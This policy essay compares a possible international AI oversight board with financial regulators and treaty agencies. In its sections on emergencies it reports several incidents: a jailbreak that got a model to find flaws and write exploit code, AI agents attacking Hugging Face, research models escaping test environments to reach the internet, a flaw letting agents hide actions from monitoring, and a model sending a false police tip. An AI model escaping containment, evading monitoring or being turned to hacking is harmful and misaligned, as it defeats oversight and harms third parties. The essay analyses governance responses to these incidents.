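Harm from AI may depend on a single ability, and averaging would obscure it. Suppose a board gave developers marks from 0 to 10 in five areas. A small laboratory gets 1 in four areas and 10 for helping people make pathogens, averaging 2.8. A large company gets 5 in every area, averaging 5. A score built like Basel's would put the stricter rules on the large company, though the small laboratory is probably the more dangerous. The board would do better to act on the highest mark, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their safety policies, where a high rating in one area is enough to trigger precautions. However, its decision would then depend on one test being right, whereas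 errors in some of the 13 figures in Basel's bank score partly cancel out.

Systemic risk is also harder to measure when a model can be copied. A developer that publishes a model's weights lets thousands of strangers copy it, which a bank can't do with its balance sheet. A board can then learn little from the developer's size about what the model may do, because the users could be anywhere and may have removed the safeguards.

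The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) used figures from the end of 2024 to set surcharges that apply from January 2027. That two-year lag is tolerable for banks but too long for frontier models, which developers replace within months.

### The FSB began without the score

Governments still founded the FSB in April 2009. That September, the G20's leaders asked it for proposals on the largest financial firms. The Basel Committee published a draft method for measuring banks' systemic importance in July 2011. The FSB used the final version that November, 31 months after its founding, to identify the first 29 systemically important banks. The banks began building up the extra capital required of them only in 2016.

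In the meantime, the FSB issued standards in 2009 on bankers' pay, which had rewarded short-term risks before the crisis, and began its peer reviews soon afterwards. Supervisors were also already cooperating across borders to watch particular firms. In November 2009 the *Financial Times* published a list of 30 of these banks and insurers, which officials had chosen by judgement rather than with a formula.

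An AI board could start in the same way. Most people could name the leading developers in 2026 without a formula. A board could use compute to find candidates, add any model that did badly in a dangerous-capability test, and ask each government to explain why it had left a company out. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a similar approach to testing for the American body they discuss. They say it should certify developers' procedures and continuous monitoring instead of single results, and state plainly that confidence in its early evaluations is only provisional.

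The comparison with 2009 is limited because the bank score combined measurements that banks were largely making already. The AI institutes would have to invent both the measurements and the formula, so 31 months may be too optimistic.

How accurately an AI board needs to measure risk depends on what the board is for. Governments can exchange incident reports once they agree what counts as an incident, and they can review each other's laws without ranking any company. To impose extra duties on a few developers, they need a threshold that the companies can't easily dispute. In 2016 a federal judge overturned the American government's decision to label the insurer MetLife as systemically important, partly because officials had not assessed how likely it was to get into financial trouble. A ban on releasing models above a set limit would need the most reliable measure, because a mistake in either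 direction would have serious consequences.

Some measures of systemic risk may never be completed. The FSB consulted in 2014 and 2015 on a way to identify systemically important investment funds and other firms that are neither banks nor insurers. It put the work aside in July 2015 and never finished it. The FSB continued its other work, but investment funds still have no equivalent of its list of systemically important banks.

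## Emergency action without a lender of last resort

Choosing which firms to watch does not rescue one that is already in trouble. In finance, a central bank can act as lender of last resort, lending to solvent banks in a panic when no one else will. AI has no such institution. The FSB does not lend either, so whatever a stability board for AI would lack by comparison must be something other than its own money.

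### How emergency lending works

A bank keeps only part of its depositors' money in cash and lends out the rest. Suppose a bank has 100 in cash and 900 in sound loans, against 930 in deposits and 70 in common equity. A rumour spreads, and depositors ask for 400. The bank pays out its cash and needs another 300 by the end of the day. It can sell its loans that quickly only at a discount, say 20%, so it has to sell loans worth 375 to raise the money. It loses 75 on the sale, more than its equity, and becomes insolvent even though its loans were sound.

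If the central bank lends it 300 against those loans, the bank does not have to sell anything. Once depositors see that they can get their money, most stop asking for it, and the bank repays the loan over the following weeks. The British journalist Walter Bagehot wrote in 1873 that a central bank should lend freely, at a high interest rate, to anyone with good security. Such lending works because the bank is short only of cash, which a central bank can create within hours, and can repay what it borrows.

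A promise alone can sometimes calm a financial crisis. In July 2012, when investors were selling Spanish and Italian bonds, Mario Draghi, by then president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The two countries' borrowing costs fell, and the bank never bought any bonds under the programme it set up to back the promise.

Emergency lending to a bank works less well when customers doubt it will survive. The Swiss central bank offered Credit Suisse up to 50 billion francs on the night of 15 March 2023. Customers kept leaving, and the government announced the sale to UBS four days later.

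### Who supplied the money in 2008 and 2009

Many European banks had dollar debts that they could not refinance, and their own central banks could not create dollars. The Federal Reserve therefore exchanged dollars for the currencies of 14 other central banks, which lent the dollars to their banks. These swaps peaked at about $580 billion in December 2008, and the Fed got all the dollars back. The IMF lent to governments, approving about $16 billion each for Hungary and Ukraine and $2 billion for Iceland in November 2008. At the London summit that founded the FSB, the G20's leaders agreed to triple the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion.

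Neither the Financial Stability Forum nor the FSB has lent money. The FSB helps its members prepare for a crisis, for example by planning how to wind up a bank that operates in many countries, but emergency loans come from the central banks and the IMF, which sit in its plenary.

A board of AI safety institutes would lack members like these. Its members could quickly agree that a dangerous model had to come offline, but most of them could only ask the developer to do it. Giving the board money to lend would not help much, because a loan would not stop an AI agent that has escaped from a test.

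### Who could stop an AI emergency

| Action | Who can take it | How fast it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting training | The developer | Hours, once it notices a problem | The developer decides when to restart |
| Withdrawing a model | The developer, if it runs the model itself | Hours | Does not reach copies of published weights |
| Government order | A government with legal power over the developer | One evening in June 2026 | Weak against developers abroad |
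| Cutting off computing power | The cloud company or data centre owner | Hours to a day | Some developers own their data centres |
| Patching exposed systems | Software maintainers, then every user | Days to many months | Does not undo a break-in |
| Sharing an alert | Whoever discovers the incident | Immediately to 15 days under current rules | Others still have to act on it |

A few companies and the governments with authority over them, mostly in the United States, control the fastest actions. A board could speed up the slower ones, since they depend on many people hearing about the same problem.

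### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable was meant for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos went to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

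The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic had announced the decision by late that evening, Fortune (2026) reported. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

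The government restored access in stages, approving Mythos for some American organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on 30 June. Fable returned for users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether there had been an emergency. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (2026) that the government believed the method gave Fable hacking abilities like those of Mythos. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models had found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders had little to compare its account with because the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

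A central bank makes a similar judgement when it decides whether a bank is solvent, but it can examine the bank's books and value its loans. There is no agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards, is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's method would probably score low on the first question and high on the third, since it mostly consisted of asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. Agreeing on such a scale in advance would be a good early task for a stability board and would not require emergency powers.

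The suspension showed that one government can take a model offline for users everywhere in an evening. Anthropic complained that the negotiation had no rules, protocol or playbook, according to TechCentral. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warned that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" that Washington could use against any developer that became inconvenient. Around the same time, Gold reports, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners, and OpenAI objected to this becoming the long-term default.

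Other authorities have weaker or slower powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model and can fine a developer that refuses, but it has had these powers only since August 2026. California has no power to shut a model down. In November a panel of experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended creating that power for cases in which a company refuses to contain its own system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

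Under that plan, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people were losing control of a system. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that an order would take effect at once, the developer could challenge it in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive effective measure and lift it once the danger had passed. The June order lacked these conditions. Anthropic said then that it wanted governments to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The state's legislature still has to pass the plan, and California could enforce it mainly because so many developers are based there.

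### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it suspended part of the training of its newest models and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (18 August 2026). Axios reported that this pause lasted two weeks. In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

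During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own test environments. The agents found unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before resuming training. Earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

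Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Pausing training delays work and costs money but does no lasting damage, so it is the closest thing in AI to an emergency loan. But OpenAI decided when to stop, which repairs were enough and when to start again, whereas a bank supervisor can overrule a bank on all three. Governments could take over some of these decisions without running the company, for example by requiring an outside evaluator to confirm the repairs before training resumes.

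Developers also have to notice the problem first. OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic found break-ins by its own models, the earliest from April, only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

### Cutting off computing power and patching software

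A cloud company can usually suspend a customer that breaks its contract. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler with about a day's notice, and a federal judge declined to order it to restore the service. A cloud company could probably stop a runaway model faster than that, if it knew which machines the model was using. But Google, Meta and xAI have their own large data centres, so they act as their own provider for much of their work. Amazon and Microsoft own stakes in developers that they host, and cutting one off would reduce the value of their investment.

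Patching is slower because the software's maintainers have to write a fix and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. On 23 October OpenAI disclosed that a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web systems use, could let attackers run their own code. The maintainers had corrected the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time, so users remained exposed for months.

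In August, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the security firm CrowdStrike and others signed a letter asking AI developers to give hospitals and infrastructure providers their best models so they could prepare. The signatories also asked governments to help coordinate and fund cyberdefence, according to The Irish Times (2026). Some of them sell security products and would gain from such spending, though that does not make the request a bad one.

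Bank supervisors can press banks to act quickly. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports that the European Central Bank told euro-area banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with the threats from new AI models. Hospitals and water companies answer to many different authorities, few of which can examine software as closely as a bank supervisor can.

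### Incident reports and the scientists' letter

An alert lets other people act before the same thing happens to them. Lawmakers have set very different deadlines for sending one.

| Rule or proposal | Time to report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Applies to developers that signed it |
| California's frontier AI law | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
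| California panel's recommendation | 48 hours | Needs legislation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |
| White House task force | Immediately | Announced in October, with reporting procedures still to be designed |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the EU's deadline, and METR compares the New York and California deadlines. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a 24-hour deadline, after which a government agency would coordinate emergency containment if needed. Its definition of an incident is unusually broad. Developers would have to explain why a model was safe for national security before releasing it, and anything that weakened a claim in that explanation would count as an incident.

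A short reporting deadline has limited effect because the clock starts only when the developer discovers the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the incident in late September, and the department learned of it in early October. A 48-hour rule would have shortened only the time between detection and notification. Better monitoring inside the company would have saved about two months.

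Reporting rules also miss incidents because of how lawmakers define an incident. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the think tank GovAI, Californian officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with each other. GovAI wants the rules to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

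American agencies took a step in that direction on 16 October with ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Misbehavior caused by a criminal tricking the agent does not count. A shared international alert system would need to cover both cases, because a hospital harmed by the agent suffers the same damage either way.

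In a letter dated 13 October, about 400 scientists asked for an international body to do this kind of work. They wanted it to keep a registry of every security incident in which a model escaped, and eventually to make the registry public. Developers would at first keep frontier models on machines not connected to outside networks, under independent oversight. The scientists asked developers to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments worked out the rest. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said the group wrote it after talking to people in AI and security, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

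The scientists conceded that better security could have prevented some of the incidents, and *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them calling these "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA, he has argued that the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to humanity. If he is right, the case for a containment standard is stronger, since a standard can prevent such failures. His argument counts more against the idea that the incidents foreshadow something much worse.

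A public registry could make companies less candid. A useful report includes what failed, what engineers knew and when, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. The registry could delay publication or remove some details, while giving governments the full reports immediately. Washington and Beijing could test a small version of this through the incident channel they agreed on in September.

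### What nobody can take back

Central banks can end a panic because depositors can put back the money they withdrew. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. According to TechCentral, Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, defends publishing weights by arguing that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. Broad access helps defenders find flaws in their own systems, but they must also fix those flaws before attackers use them, and the Brotli case suggests that fixes can take a long time.

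Some damage from AI is also permanent. A bank's depositors can be repaid in full with interest, but nobody can make stolen medical records secret again, and money would not contain a pathogen made with a model's help. Financial crises cause harm that loans can't repair too, such as lost jobs and homes, but emergency lending at least stops the panic causing it.

Central banks also have good reasons to step in. Protecting the financial system is their job, they earn interest on the loans, and they are praised if the panic ends. In an AI emergency, a developer that withdraws its best model loses customers to rivals, and a government that orders the withdrawal weakens its own industry. An AI safety institute might want to act, but it usually can't. A foreign government whose hospitals were under attack would probably have the strongest reason to act, but it would have no authority over the model.

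### Moral hazard

If banks and their creditors expect a rescue, they can take larger risks, keep the profits in good years and leave the public with the losses in bad ones. Economists call this moral hazard. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns, and critics complained that this would lead other firms to expect the same. Six months later the government let Lehman Brothers fail. The next day the Fed agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion, because the panic after Lehman threatened to bring down much more of the financial system. Refusing a rescue can therefore do more harm than the carelessness it is meant to discourage. The high interest rate Bagehot recommended for emergency loans and the extra capital that large banks have held since the crisis are attempts to keep rescues available while reducing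 the incentive to take excessive risks.

No institution could undo the harm from a badly contained model, so AI developers can't expect a rescue of that kind. On this argument, they should be more careful than banks, but they can still take too many risks because much of the harm falls on strangers. When a bank fails, its shareholders lose their own money first. Lawsuits could make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for attacks by its agents.

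Smaller kinds of help can also create moral hazard. If governments pay to patch everyone's systems, developers can release hacking-capable models sooner and leave taxpayers with part of the cost. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report incidents early and candidly. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, describes a similar request from the White House task force to federal agencies. Such protection reduces the legal consequences of an accident for the developer, but without it the developer has a reason to hide the accident. Limiting the protection to regulators' fines, so that victims could still sue, would keep most of the incentive to be careful.

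AI companies could still end up with an ordinary bailout. They and the firms that build their data centres have borrowed heavily, and the Bank of England warned in November that this creates risks for the financial system. If those debts threatened the banks, central banks would lend to the banks as they did in 2008. This lending would protect depositors without making any AI model safer.

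## A network of regulators compared with a treaty agency

In June 2026 the US government used its legal power over Anthropic to make the company switch off its newest models in an evening. No other government had that power, and a board modelled on the FSB would not give it to them. Some people who want an international body for AI would therefore prefer a treaty agency such as the IAEA. A treaty can oblige a country to admit foreign inspectors, while regulators in a network can only ask each other for information.

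### The two forms side by side

| | Network of regulators | Treaty agency |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | Months, by a declaration of leaders or ministers | A month to many years after signature, because states have to ratify |
| Legal force | None, until members put the rules into their own law | Binds the states that ratify |
| Inspection | Each member inspects its own firms and shares what its law allows | Foreign inspectors may enter the sites that the treaty covers |
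| Revision | Members agree a new text | Amendments need ratification, though technical rules often have a shortcut |
| Exit | A member stops attending or stops applying the rules | Written notice, often of three months to a year |
| Parliaments | Vote only if a rule needs new legislation | Usually vote on joining, and rarely afterwards |

Treaty agencies can revise their rules faster than people often assume. After the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in November 2019 to add such agents to the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. The change took effect the following June without ratification. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), also a treaty agency, keeps its technical standards in 19 annexes that it updates as aircraft change. Regroup Playbook explains that national regulators apply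 and enforce these standards, so ICAO's daily work is not very different from the Basel Committee's.

A government can also leave a treaty fairly easily. A notice period gives other countries time to react but does not stop a government that has decided to leave. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later and tested a bomb in 2006. The United States gave the World Health Organization a year's notice and left in January 2026.

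Inspection rights are the main attraction of a treaty, but they vary widely. The IAEA's inspectors got access to whole national nuclear programmes only through separate agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to open. If the IAEA finds a violation in another country, it can report that country to the UN Security Council, where the same five have a veto. An AI agency with these rules would have the least access in the United States and China, where developers build most frontier models.

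The Chemical Weapons Convention would be a better model than the G20 and the Financial Stability Board. Its rules are the same for every member, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military stockpiles. A plant's owner may cover equipment or withhold papers that have nothing to do with the treaty, and a similar rule might keep model weights secret. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member's territory, but none has done so in more than 25 years.

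### How long treaties take

Wagman praised the financial system for working without decades of ratification. Some treaties take decades to ratify, but others have moved about as fast as the G20 did in 2009.

| Treaty | Talks began | Opened for signature | In force | Wait after signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO's founding convention | November 1944 | December 1944 | April 1947 | 2 years 4 months |
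| IAEA statute | 1954 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 9 months |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 1 month |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | Over 30 years so far |

Much of the difference in how long treaties take to come into effect comes from how many countries, and which ones, must ratify them first. The early notification convention needed three countries. The IAEA's statute needed 18, including at least three of five named powers, and the Chemical Weapons Convention needed any 65. The test ban treaty needs all 44 named countries, and nine are missing, including the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

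If an AI treaty could take effect only after the United States and China ratified it, either country could hold it up for decades. Without that requirement, the treaty could take effect quickly but would not cover most frontier development.

A treaty body can do some work before its treaty takes effect. The preparatory commission for the nuclear test ban treaty built a worldwide system of about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. But the commission cannot send inspectors until the treaty is in force.

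Networks are quick to set up but can be slow to have an effect. Basel III took more than eight years from agreement to full application, about twice as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention took to enter into force after signature. However, the convention had gone through twelve years of talks before it was signed.

The existing treaty talks closest to AI concern autonomous weapons, and their record supports pessimism about an AI treaty. Countries meet in Geneva under a convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus, so one government can block any decision. On 21 November 2026, in the 14th year of discussions, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without promising that it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026)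 reports that nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules and that the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed.

### The scholarly case for networks

In *The Real New World Order* (1997), the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter called cooperation between national agencies "fast, flexible, and effective". One of her main examples was the Basel Committee's capital rule of 1988, which the central bank governors of a few rich countries agreed on without a treaty. Regulators in such networks usually deal with problems that every country already polices at home, such as fraud, pollution and bank failure. Each country can enforce its own law better if the others apply similar rules, so she thought such agreements largely enforce themselves.

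*A New World Order* (Slaughter, 2004) explains that networks of regulators get their power from their members' home agencies. Officials can only persuade each other in meetings, but their agencies have legal authority. The people who design a rule therefore also carry it out, whereas treaty negotiators hand their text to legislatures and ministries that may not want it.

Slaughter drew on Kal Raustiala's study of securities, antitrust and environmental regulators, which found that networks spread the rules of strong regulators to weaker ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission trained hundreds of foreign officials a year and signed cooperation agreements meant to transplant features of American law. One regulator described this to Raustiala as spreading the "regulatory gospel". Countries setting up a new regulator often asked for this help. Raustiala expected rules to converge most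 where one agency dominated its field.

Frontier AI has no such agency. The United States has most of the developers but few federal rules that other countries could adopt. The EU has the most comprehensive law, but Chatham House finds that other countries have not copied it as they copied earlier European rules. Many have avoided strict regulation or made their own arrangements with Washington or Beijing. Also, few AI institutes could give their officials the authority at home that Slaughter had in mind.

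Chris Brummer, a law professor who studies finance, argued in 2011 that international financial rules constrain countries more than their non-binding status suggests. A country that ignores them can damage its reputation and pay more to borrow, and institutions such as the IMF consider the rules when they assess it. On his account, these pressures allow soft law to work without courts, so similar rules would probably be much weaker in a field that lacks them.

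Defenders and critics also disagree about accountability. Slaughter argued in 1997 that networks leave power with officials who answer to their own citizens, whereas a large international bureaucracy might answer to nobody. By 2004 Slaughter thought the charge that networks lack accountability raised the question "Accountability to whom?" A Federal Reserve official answers to Congress, but a rule the official helps write may also affect borrowers in Brazil. Agencies can sign cooperation agreements without a legislative vote. When a rule needs legislation, a parliament can change it, as the European Parliament did with capital requirements for small-business loans, but only after its regulators have agreed to it.

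### The scholarly case against them

Pierre-Hugues Verdier, another law professor, thinks that networks fail for political reasons. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009), which summarises an article of the same name, he argues that national regulators answer to their own legislatures and industries, so they can't simply pursue what would be best for the world. When a standard costs some countries more than others, they argue about who should pay. A bank supervisor can't settle the argument by offering a concession on trade, so the group either weakens the standard or adopts the one that powerful countries want. Regulators then come under pressure at home to apply the standard loosely, and the network has little power to stop them.

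Verdier tested this on banking, securities and antitrust. Networks did well where interests already agreed, for example when regulators in rich countries pursued securities fraud together or simplified merger reviews. They did badly where burdens fell unevenly. The first Basel rule raised bank capital in the early 1990s, but banks gradually persuaded their national regulators to loosen it. Offshore financial centres attracted business partly through lax rules, so they had little reason to help foreign investigators until stronger countries put pressure on them.

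*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009), written by a defender of networks, takes Verdier's central claim to be that countries can ignore the networks. It replies that networks have many achievements, including bank capital standards, accounting standards and agreements between countries to accept each other's drug approvals. Some of these fit Verdier's account, since a country that accepts foreign drug approvals reduces its own agency's work.

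Both men were writing just as governments were creating the FSB. Leaders can make concessions that supervisors can't, and the FSB and the Basel Committee have since added peer reviews and grades, so two of Verdier's complaints have been addressed. Compliance has improved in places, but the EU received a failing grade without being punished and the American rules have stalled, as he would have predicted.

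### What kind of problem frontier AI is

Networks of regulators handle some AI problems well. If two governments use the same method for testing a model, both save time and can compare results, and neither gains much by secretly using a different method. The same is true of common formats for incident reports.

Slowing down a race is harder. Suppose two governments each value mutual restraint at 3 and a race at 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other government does, racing is worth 1 more, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. A penalty of 2 for cheating would make restraint the better choice if both were sure that cheating would be detected. But if the chance of detection is below 50%, the expected penalty is less than 1, and racing is still the better choice.

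Wagman and Amodei both describe frontier AI as a race in which competition discourages restraint. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Hassabis said they would welcome a slower pace, but Amodei said a binding deal for both sides to slow down would be very hard to achieve, according to Il Foglio's *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026).

In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Deakin University researcher Muhammad Amir argues that an AI pause would fail because each side would have to trust the other. But he argues that a rule requiring people to authorise lethal force serves the army that adopts it even if its enemy doesn't, since no commander wants weapons that start fighting on their own. He says the same of emergency hotlines between rivals.

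Containment during tests probably falls somewhere in between. A developer has its own reasons to stop its agents from breaking into other companies, but good containment takes time and most of the victims are strangers. A network could probably agree on a containment standard, but it would be harder to check that a developer kept to it when a competitor was about to release a better model.

### The calls for an agency in 2026

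The Finnish and Norwegian plan of September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is the most prominent call for a new institution. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it at the launch. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

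The passage on the institution is more cautious. In it, the signatories ask UN members only to explore the idea, building on existing international mechanisms, and mention neither a treaty nor inspectors. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the declaration does not define the capability thresholds at which the institution would act. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the declaration.

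The two founders have been more specific in interviews. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects it just for being under the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman"*, a Romanian account of reporting by Politico. Støre also hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the proposal, because they are more focused than the UN. The leading advocates of an agency are therefore willing to begin in the G7 and G20, the groups that created the FATF and the FSB.

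António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the declaration. On 23 November he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so a successor would have to pursue the framework.

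Two days later, a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the EU had objected, although the president of the European Commission had signed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration two months earlier. Support for a new institution in principle therefore does not guarantee votes for a particular UN text.

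LaForge and Orr want middle powers to require safety tests for access to their markets. PYMNTS reports that they also want these countries to share testing facilities and agree on red lines for frontier AI before the Geneva summit in June 2027. Il Foglio's article adds that middle powers can convene others without seeming to want to dominate them.

Others doubt that such countries would stay together. Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) predicts that shifting groups of countries will cooperate on particular projects, because their interests differ and either superpower may try to stop them. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that a policy adviser at a June meeting in Ottawa said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development. The adviser took this as a reason to build a coalition with enough chips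 of its own. Leicht draws the opposite lesson in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, arguing that safety advocates in these countries should turn from global governance to national interests.

### Inspectors in data centres

The best argument for an agency is that it could inspect training runs that could produce a dangerous model. In a network, American officials would check American data centres and Chinese officials would check Chinese ones, and neither government would have much reason to believe the other's report. International inspectors with a right of entry could give both governments some assurance. In 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, while leaving other questions to individual countries.

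Amir objects that nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor, because data, algorithms and talent are spread across the world. But large training runs are easier to find, since they need many thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would compare those records with the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.

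Suppose a developer used 1% of its chips for a run that it had not declared. Inspectors who checked 100 chips at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.63. With 300 chips the chance would be 95%. Either chance would be enough to make restraint the better choice in the example of the two governments.

The calculation assumes that the chips record their use accurately and that inspectors know where every chip is. A government could hide a data centre, and a developer could improve a model with much less computing power after its main training run. An agency would also need skilled staff. Chatham House estimates that the £100 million Britain first committed to its AI institute over two years is less than the large developers spend in a week.

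Washington and Beijing would not accept such inspectors at present either. Chatham House calls enforceable agreements "politically untenable" for both. Checking the chips without revealing a model's weights would address part of China's objection to outside verification, but not the American objection to foreign limits.

### A network first and a treaty later

Governments might begin with a network and add a treaty when they can. Slaughter reports Raustiala's finding that formal agreements often become easier once regulators' rules have converged. Officials would already share definitions and would know which parts of a draft treaty were workable.

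Nuclear accident reporting moved from voluntary guidelines to a treaty. In 1985 the IAEA published guidelines on what countries should tell each other after a release of radiation. When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments then based the early notification convention on the guidelines and signed it five months after the explosion. The guidelines saved time, but the disaster made governments willing to agree to a treaty, and a treaty agency already existed to draft it.

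A network can also take a treaty's place, as happened in antitrust. The first attempt at global competition rules failed with the Havana Charter in 1947, according to Verdier's *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). In 2001 members of the World Trade Organization agreed to negotiate a framework on competition, and around the same time the United States proposed an informal International Competition Network. Slaughter writes that the United States favoured networks because it disagreed with many trading partners about antitrust and had much to lose in treaty talks. The trade negotiators dropped competition in 2004, while the network still exists. Many developing countries had also opposed the talks, so the network was not the only reason they failed, but it gave the United States an alternative to offer.

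The two outcomes fit Verdier's distinction. Every country near a reactor wanted to be told about an accident, whereas countries disagreed about what competition law should forbid. If AI follows the same pattern, a duty to report incidents is more likely than a limit on training to become a treaty obligation.

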